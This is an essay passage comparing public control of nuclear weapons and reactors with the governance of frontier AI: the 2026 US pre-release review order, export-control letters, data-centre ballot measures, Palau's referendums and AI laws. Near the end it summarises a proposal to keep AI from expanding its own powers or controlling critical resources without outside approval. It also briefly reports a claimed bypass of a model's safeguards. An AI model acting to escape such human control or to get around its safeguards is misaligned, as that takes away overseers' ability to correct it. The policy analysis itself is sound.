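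In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West reject the comparison with the nuclear arms race, arguing that AI isn't itself a weapon and only supports or automates decisions. This argument has since weakened. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that bypassing the safeguards on its sister model Fable could make a "cyber weapon" work.

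Khlaaf and Myers West's other argument has held up better. They complain that AI companies now both measure the risks of their technology and decide whether to accept them, and use the race with China to justify looser standards. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped to found the formal analysis of risk, thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it. He proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a one in 10,000 chance of death a year, roughly the risk of everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West judge the nuclear past too generously, since governments hid accidents with their weapons and never asked voters what risk they would accept. But a numerical limit at least gives the public something to argue about, and governments had agreed on none for AI.

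### Who decides whether a model is released

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them. The National Security Agency, an intelligence service, decides which models the order covers, and its method is classified. Participation is officially voluntary. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points to a clause under which nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system by executive order unless Congress had authorised one by statute.

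Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department can apply these rules to a single company by letter, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

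Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the legal basis plausible if the order covers a model's weights, the file needed to run a copy. He doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review raises similar doubts. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and that bill would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

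The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the test had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Outsiders could not tell who was right and had no published standard by which to judge.

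On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had vetted. It said this should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. This seems right, since a company that knows its model could suddenly become unavailable has good reason to comply. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that a senior official, Emil Michael, expects to use export controls again on companies that don't cooperate.

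The government withdrew two of the world's best models in an afternoon, which shows that a state can stop a company from selling a model. This is evidence against one kind of lock-in. But a few officials made that choice, much as a few officials decided that Britain would build the bomb, and Congress had not voted on any of it.

In late September the White House also took a gentler approach. Six companies signed a one-page accord promising audits and outside evaluations, which Trump described as self-policing (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On the same day he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. French officials call their warheads "deterrence", which makes it awkward to oppose them. The new American term could similarly make it awkward to support the bill in Congress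 to ban superintelligence, since in official language that is now the name for all AI.

### Compared with nuclear secrecy

Officials finished the framework for reviewing models by the beginning of August. They then told a handful of companies that they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to see it. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

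On 30 October the White House's cyber office withheld all 30 records that it listed in response to the lawsuit. The records total 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026)). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that officials did this despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The public therefore doesn't know which models the framework covers or who has seen it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it is also unclear whether companies may still share their models with other governments. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even say that it took place.

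Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon might itself help somebody build one. But that doesn't justify hiding the legal basis of the reviews or the list of models they cover. The secrecy also seems to be spreading, as nuclear secrecy did. In June officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By contrast, in 1946 the State Department published a full plan for controlling the atomic bomb so that citizens could discuss it.

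The main difference is that private companies own the technology. This adds a layer of secrecy, because companies can treat as trade secrets information that the government doesn't classify. In April Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public and offered it to about 50 partners. Stanger accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that one company made such a decision alone, with no public deliberation.

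Information also gets out more easily because private companies develop AI. Anthropic publicly described the June order, OpenAI objected to the restrictions it faced, and in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement calling for international work on how to pace AI development. Francis Perrin could warn de Gaulle about the French bomb only in a top secret note, whereas a worried AI researcher can resign and post the reasons online, though confidentiality agreements and valuable shares may discourage this.

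### What voters did in November

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large developments. These results come from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election tracker Ballotpedia.

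Only five of the 40 measures banned data centres completely, and another twelve banned some of them, usually the large ones. Three in Maine stopped development for just six months. Nine of the 40 had no legal force, and about half of the 41 contests were in Ohio. Still, the results are impressive given how much the other side spent. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. More than half of the measures came from citizens' initiatives rather than from officials.

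Some measures also protect the public's right to decide later. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters to approve any development that exceeds a certain size or demand for power or water. Swiss voters rejected a similar rule for nuclear weapons in 1963. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

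Investors took the election seriously. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent to nearly 12 per cent below its October record, and a month later it was slightly lower. Lee reports in *Investors wipe US$2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* that the bank UBS estimates pauses in construction could threaten around 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity the United States expects to add in 2028.

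Shareholders who believed nobody could stop the build-out would have had no reason to sell over an election. But shareholders were also worried about interest rates and whether AI would ever repay its cost. Nishant and Valetkevitch (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, report that two smaller infrastructure companies, CoreWeave and Nebius, had lost at least half their value since 6 October. A crash can bankrupt owners without removing what they built. After the telecoms crash of 2001, the fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground and other companies bought them cheaply. Even on the UBS estimate, most of the planned capacity would open.

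### A vote on a building or on a technology?

Most of the voters were deciding about electricity bills, water, noise and land. A voter could oppose a data centre and still use a chatbot without contradiction, because the same model can run in another state. Data centres also have uses other than AI, such as streaming television. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey projection that AI will account for about 70 per cent of data-centre capacity by 2030.

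A town that refuses a data centre may therefore only move it elsewhere, and may even help the companies that built first. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* advises developers that state law often protects projects with existing approvals, and that data centres already running will face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

Local refusals can add up, though. The protesters at Wyhl were also objecting to a single reactor, and decades later Germany closed its last reactor. If enough towns refuse data centres, computing power becomes scarcer and more expensive everywhere, which slows AI whatever the voters intended. Opponents had already helped to disrupt the industry before the November vote. S&P Global counted more than 145 projects delayed or cancelled by early August, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*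 (Betz, 2026).

The issue has also reached state politics. Texas elected a governor who had campaigned for a moratorium on new data centres, and Ohio elected one who supports a moratorium. In an election-day poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice, but the subject ranked last of the five in the survey. These votes gave people a real democratic choice about where to build data centres, but not about how fast to develop AI or what risks to accept, so they are only indirect evidence of what Americans want from AI.

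### How far the nuclear comparison holds

| | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear reactors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The state | Companies or the state | Mostly private companies |
| Everyday users | None | Everyone on the grid, mostly without noticing | More than a billion people |
| Life of the equipment | Decades | Decades | About five years for chips, decades for buildings and grid connections |
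| Main cost of stopping alone | A rival keeps its weapons | Replacing the electricity | Rivals move ahead, and users lose a service |
| Copying | Needs uranium or plutonium and factories | Needs years of construction | A finished model copies like any other file, but training a new one needs data centres |

AI is most like the bomb in its military use, where giving it up depends on what rivals do, and in how few people decide. Commercial AI is more like nuclear power, because the main obstacles to giving it up are money, habits and skills, which a country could deal with over several years if it had a replacement.

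Because civilians use AI, it is harder to give up than a warhead, but easier for the public to judge. Stanger argues that a small circle of experts could develop restraint over nuclear weapons, whereas restraint over AI depends on the public's own habits. She underrates the unions, churches and women's groups that helped keep Sweden from building a bomb. But she is right that ordinary people know far more about AI from experience than anyone outside a government ever knew about warheads. They know less about the models that matter most for safety, because companies may use those models for months before the public sees them.

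The speed of change in AI also both helps and hinders democratic control. New nuclear weapons stay in service for decades, so one decision binds several generations of voters. AI companies have to replace their chips every few years, and each replacement is a chance to buy fewer. But a legislature may also need a few years to pass a law, and by then nobody uses the models it regulates. The Collingridge dilemma is worse when new versions of a technology keep arriving before people have understood the previous ones.

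The most serious flaw in comparing AI to nuclear weapons is that AI models can be copied quickly. A government can dismantle a warhead, and inspectors can check roughly how much enriched uranium a country has made, as they did in South Africa. Nobody can count the copies of a model once its weights have been published or stolen, because copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Once a model has spread, governments can only limit the harm it does.

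## Arrangements that would keep the choice open

By the time voters had any say over most nuclear weapons and reactors, refusing meant scrapping something that already existed. Reformers want the public to have a say earlier and to be able to change its mind later. Governments have tried several of the reformers' proposals, so we can judge those by their results.

### Votes, expiry dates and dismantling funds

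If a vote is held before the first large contract is signed, little money is lost when voters refuse. Austria voted on a reactor that was already finished, whereas Switzerland will vote before anyone builds a new one. But early voters know the least about a technology, so they also need a chance to reconsider.

Voters can sometimes close down a technology that is already in use. In June 1989 the voters of Sacramento, California, decided by about 53 per cent to 47 to close Rancho Seco, a working nuclear reactor, and the city's public utility, which owned it, shut it down the next day. Because the owner was public, nobody had to compensate a private company. The reactor had also performed badly for years, which made it easier to give up.

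An expiry date makes legislators decide again, because the law lapses if they do nothing. In 2001 the US Congress gave the government 16 surveillance powers that would end in 2005 unless Congress renewed them. It later made 14 of them permanent. After several renewals, the other two lapsed in March 2020, including the power officials had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Expiry dates can end a policy, but legislators can also remove them, just as the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty removed that treaty's expiry date in 1995.

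The timing of a renewal vote matters because legislators tend to renew a programme when the alternative is losing it overnight. Suppose a law authorises a submarine fleet for 30 years. If parliament rejected a successor in year 15, it would have 15 years to find other work for the shipyards and negotiate with rivals, but only one year if it waited until year 29 to vote.

Governments can also secure money for dismantling in advance. The United States requires reactor owners to set it aside while their reactors run. For weapons, the best precedent is the Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress started in 1991 with up to $400 million from the defence budget. Over two decades it helped former Soviet states deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. The money made disarmament affordable for Ukraine but did not protect it from Russia, which promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and invaded 20 years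 later.

### Opening the files

Time limits on secrecy already exist, but they often exempt nuclear weapons. The United States automatically declassifies most records after 25 years, except for information about nuclear weapons that falls under its atomic energy law. A French law of 2008 permanently closes archives that could help someone design, build, use or locate such weapons. A better rule would treat designs separately from records of costs, accidents and policy advice. French deputies could have read Francis Perrin's 1959 warning to de Gaulle, for example, without learning how to build a bomb.

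Voluntary openness may not last. The United States published the size of its nuclear stockpile in 2010, stopped under Donald Trump in 2019 and resumed under Joe Biden in 2021. A law requiring publication would at least force a government that wanted secrecy to ask legislators for it.

Independent research needs similar protection. From 1972 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which published a detailed study of the effects of nuclear war in 1979. Congress closed the office in 1995 by ending its funding. In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, although Britain, France and Russia voted against it. None of those three governments can close the panel alone, but the panel depends on published research and whatever information governments choose to share.

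One ten-thousandth of Britain's planned spending on its military nuclear programme would provide about £1.6 million a year for research. Finding that money would be easier than keeping ministers from choosing who gets it.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who study a question, hear from both sides and make a recommendation. South Korea used one in 2017 to decide whether to finish two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were nearly 30 per cent complete. In an initial survey of about 20,000 people, 37 per cent wanted to finish them, 28 per cent wanted to stop and 36 per cent were undecided. After a month of study, 59.5 per cent of the 471 participants voted to finish them, but 53 per cent wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The government, which had campaigned against the reactors, resumed construction.

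A year earlier, about two-thirds of a jury of some 350 people in South Australia rejected a plan to store other countries' high-level nuclear waste. The state government, which had been interested in the plan, later dropped it.

In both cases the citizens disappointed the government that had convened them, which suggests that such groups can be more than symbolic. But the governments set the questions and were free to ignore the answers. No nuclear-armed government appears to have asked an assembly whether to keep its weapons. Secrecy would be an obstacle, but a smaller one if the assembly considered cost, risk and alternatives without discussing targets and designs.

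### Palau's ten votes

Palau, a Pacific island country with about 15,000 people at the time, gave its voters much more power than that. The United States captured the islands from Japan in the Second World War and then governed them as a United Nations trust territory. Palauans remembered the fighting and knew what American nuclear tests had done to people in the Marshall Islands.

In 1979 Palau's drafters wrote a constitution that restricted nuclear weapons, power plants and waste. Under the text in Constitute Project's *Palau 1981 (rev. 1992)* (1981), nobody may use, test, store or dispose of them in Palau unless three-quarters of voters approve in a referendum on that specific question. The American ambassador warned that the clause might keep out warships, but the drafters kept it, and 92 per cent of voters approved the constitution. Palau's legislature then nullified the result and had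 the text rewritten to suit Washington. Only 31 per cent of voters accepted the new version, and 78 per cent approved the original in July 1980.

Palauans also wanted self-government and money. Under a proposed Compact of Free Association, the United States would take charge of defence and could bring in nuclear-capable ships without disclosing whether they carried nuclear weapons. Palau would receive nearly $1 billion in aid, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Palau Shifts Nuclear Stand* (1987). Because the Compact allowed these ships, it needed 75 per cent of the vote to pass.

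| Date | Question | Yes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1983 | Approve the Compact | 62.1% | Fell short |
| September 1984 | Approve the Compact | 67.1% | Fell short |
| February 1986 | Approve the Compact | 72.2% | Fell short |
| December 1986 | Approve the Compact | 66.0% | Fell short |
| June 1987 | Approve the Compact | 67.6% | Fell short |
| 4 August 1987 | Exempt the Compact from the 75% rule | 73.3% | Courts annulled it |
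| 21 August 1987 | Approve the Compact | 73.0% | Fell short once the exemption was void |
| February 1990 | Approve the Compact | 60.8% | Fell short |
| November 1992 | Exempt the Compact from the 75% rule | 62.4% | Passed |
| November 1993 | Approve the Compact | 68.4% | Passed |

The Compact failed in Palau's February 1986 vote, though it would have passed if 198 voters had changed sides. President Lazarus Salii declared it approved anyway. That September, Palau's highest court ruled that the Compact violated the constitution's nuclear clauses, as a plaintiffs' lawyer reported in *Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands* (1986).

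Before the December vote, the government closed the public schools and required teachers to campaign for the Compact, according to Cultural Survival's *Banning Nuclear Weapons*. That account was written by someone who observed the vote for a minority-rights group and clearly sympathised with the opponents, but it also describes polling day as calm and well run. In mid-1987 Salii, citing a lack of money, put two-thirds of government employees on unpaid leave. Opponents of the Compact faced death threats and firebombs, and the father of one of the women challenging the August amendment in court was murdered. The women withdrew their case but revived it in 1988, after a judge found that violence had forced them to withdraw. The courts struck down the amendment because the legislature had not followed the required procedure.

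The 75 per cent rule was easier to get around than it looked, because amending the constitution took only a simple majority of voters nationwide, provided the amendment also won in three-quarters of Palau's states. Supporters of the Compact finally used this route properly in 1992. The following year a simple majority was enough to approve the Compact, which took effect in October 1994.

Opponents told the Supreme Court that repeated votes and American economic pressure amounted to coercion. Chief Justice Ngiraklsong (1994), in *Wong v Nakamura*, rejected this argument because the opponents had no evidence that either had changed anyone's vote. That is a demanding test, since people can feel worn down or short of money without being able to prove that this changed their vote.

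Repeated votes favoured supporters, who had to win only once. If each of eight votes had an independent one in ten chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 57 per cent. A minimum interval between votes would have reduced this advantage. But a majority backed the Compact all eight times, so the rule also let a minority delay it for ten years.

It is less clear that voters wanted the nuclear part. The 1983 ballot asked about it separately, and only 52.9 per cent approved it, nine points below the Compact itself. Later ballots left out the separate question, so voters who wanted the aid had to accept the ships.

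Palau's exemption from the rule covers only the Compact and lasts only as long as the Compact and the constitution conflict, so a nuclear power station would still need 75 per cent approval. Palau also ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2018.

### A second consent for launch

Referendums are too slow for a decision to launch nuclear weapons, so reformers want to require a leader to get another person's agreement first. In 2018 the American scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that, before a first strike, the defence secretary should certify that the order is authentic and the attorney general should certify that it is legal. Because the president could dismiss either official, this requirement probably wouldn't stop a determined president, though it might stop a hasty one.

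Legislators would be more independent. Since 2016 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill to forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised the strike, but Congress has never passed it.

One incident suggests that a second person's consent can matter. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships were harassing the Soviet submarine B-59, and by one crew member's account its exhausted captain ordered a nuclear torpedo made ready. Another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. Accounts differ on how close they came to firing. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the whole group of submarines and was aboard that one by luck.

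A no-first-use pledge restricts a government's policy on using nuclear weapons, rather than the person who can order a launch. China has had one since 1964. The Soviet Union made the same pledge in 1982, but after the Cold War, East German archives revealed plans for early nuclear strikes in Europe. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. Outsiders can't verify a promise about intentions, but they have more reason to believe it if the government also stores its warheads away from its missiles, because preparing a surprise attack would then take longer and be easier to see.

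AI could also make decisions without any person's consent. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose a similar rule for AI in general. They measure a system's control by multiplying how many decisions it makes, how much each matters, how widely each spreads, and the share that take effect without anyone being able to reverse them. If that share is zero for decisions that are very hard to undo, the system has no control over them, however capable it is. Shu and Wei also propose keeping AI from directly controlling critical resources or expanding its own powers without outside approval.

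Shu and Wei present a theorem that these limits keep humans in charge. The limits cap the AI's control, but the proof doesn't show that the cap is lower than the control humans keep. The proposal also has no track record. Shu and Wei acknowledge that it might fail because human review takes time and money, which gives competing organisations a reason to cut it.

### Treaties against rivals

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons, and nearly every state belongs to it, including the great powers, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

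Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated for years over a system of verification, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. They were still discussing verification in August 2026, with only five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a 2027 review conference, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Adding checks to a treaty has proved very hard once states are used to belonging without them.

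The convention did stop governments from openly claiming a right to biological weapons, and the Soviet Union had to hide its programme. But a state deciding whether to give up its own deterrent needs more assurance than its rival's reluctance to admit to having a weapons programme.

The treaty banning nuclear weapons, reproduced in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires more of its members. A nuclear-armed state that joins must immediately take its weapons out of operation and, within 60 days, submit a plan for destroying them under verification at its own expense. In 2022 the members set a ten-year limit for the destruction. These requirements are untested because no nuclear-armed state has joined. Membership is growing slowly, from 74 states in March 2026 to 75 in December.

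The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They rejected the "fallacy of nuclear deterrence", in the wording of *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with donors, but put off creating a trust fund. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that they called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control.

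Another 46 countries sent observers, but Jiji Press reports that Japan and the members of NATO stayed away. Melissa Parke, the campaigner who had complained of fatalism in 2025, credited the conference with influencing Britain's new inquiry into its test veterans and a French decision to expand compensation. Both came within about a week of the meeting, but the timing is only weak evidence that it influenced them.

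By contrast, the 130 states at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's conference in May 2026 could not agree, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). States can agree on disarmament more easily when those that would have to disarm are absent.

Chemical weapons offer the most encouraging precedent. The 1993 convention banning them set deadlines for destruction and provided for inspections, and both Russia and the United States joined. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, though years late. However, Syria cheated, and Russia and the United States could still rely on their nuclear weapons. A ban can therefore work on weapons that governments already own, provided that those governments want to join.

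### What the AI laws and proposals allow

Three American states now have laws on frontier AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares them, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits.

International proposals are less definite. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year, Al Jazeera reported. A week later, Andy Burnham announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

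| Arrangement | Status | Main contents | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | None |
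| Paris Call | Voluntary | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | None |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed | Human oversight, disclosure, independent checks, beneficial use | Undecided |
| UN framework | Proposed | Management of AI risks, with independent oversight | Undecided |

The state laws require companies to disclose and, in Illinois, to undergo audits, but a company that truthfully reports a danger can still release the model. California came closer to a power to block releases in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. The European Union's AI Act does let officials order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

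Disclosure still helps voters, because they can't object to a risk they have never heard of. Californians could go further by passing laws through popular initiative, without waiting for their legislature, but New Yorkers have no such procedure. So far, the clearest cases of American voters refusing any part of AI are the local votes on data centres.

The Manchester Compact could reach further than the Paris Call because the G20 includes both the United States and China. But it would need their agreement, and governments often reach agreement by removing binding commitments. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that Britain should insist on the independent checks from the start, even if fewer countries sign. Burnham's principle that humans must keep control also needs a definition, since a person who approves a thousand AI decisions an hour has only nominal control over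 them.

Timing matters even more for AI than for reactors, because nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. A power to refuse therefore has to apply before release or, for models that companies use internally, before or during training. The waiting periods Amodei has proposed would allow time for such a decision, but somebody outside the company would need the authority to make it.

### Two objections

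People who are free to choose may choose the dangerous option. The South Korean assembly chose to finish the reactors, and Palauans repeatedly voted for a Compact that admitted nuclear-capable ships. Experts and officials have also made dangerous choices, often with less scrutiny, but that is little comfort if the voters' mistake kills people in other countries or leaves nobody able to correct it.

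Voters could reasonably require a larger majority for steps that their successors cannot undo. Publishing the weights of a very dangerous model would be such a step, whereas a five-year contract to use it would not. But refusal can also do permanent harm. If delaying AI holds up a cure, some patients will die before it arrives. Requiring a larger majority therefore makes sense only where going ahead could do much more harm than waiting.

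The second objection is that an entrenched ban takes choices away from later voters, just as an arsenal does. Under Palau's rule, slightly more than a quarter of the voters could overrule the rest. Austria put its ban on nuclear power into its constitution in 1999, so lifting it now takes two-thirds of parliament. Bans also create lock-in because engineers retire and nobody replaces them. Still, the effects of a ban are easier to reverse than the destruction of cities in a nuclear war, because a country that lifts a ban can buy skills and equipment from abroad, as Italy may do for its reactors.

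Putting an expiry date on a ban would reduce the problem. Voters could adopt a ban for 15 years and then decide again, with a fixed interval between votes so that neither side could wear the other down with repeated votes. This suits reactors and data centres better than weapons treaties, since a rival might prepare for the day the ban ended. The treaty banning nuclear weapons has no time limit but lets a member leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A member at war when the notice runs out remains bound until the war ends, even though its voters would probably most want to leave during the war.

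Voters who entrench a ban should also have to reach the majority they require of later voters. Palauans did so in 1980, when 78 per cent approved a constitution with a 75 per cent rule, although they were voting on the whole document and not the rule alone. In 1992, the rule was set aside for the Compact with 62.4 per cent of the vote, less than the 75 per cent it required.
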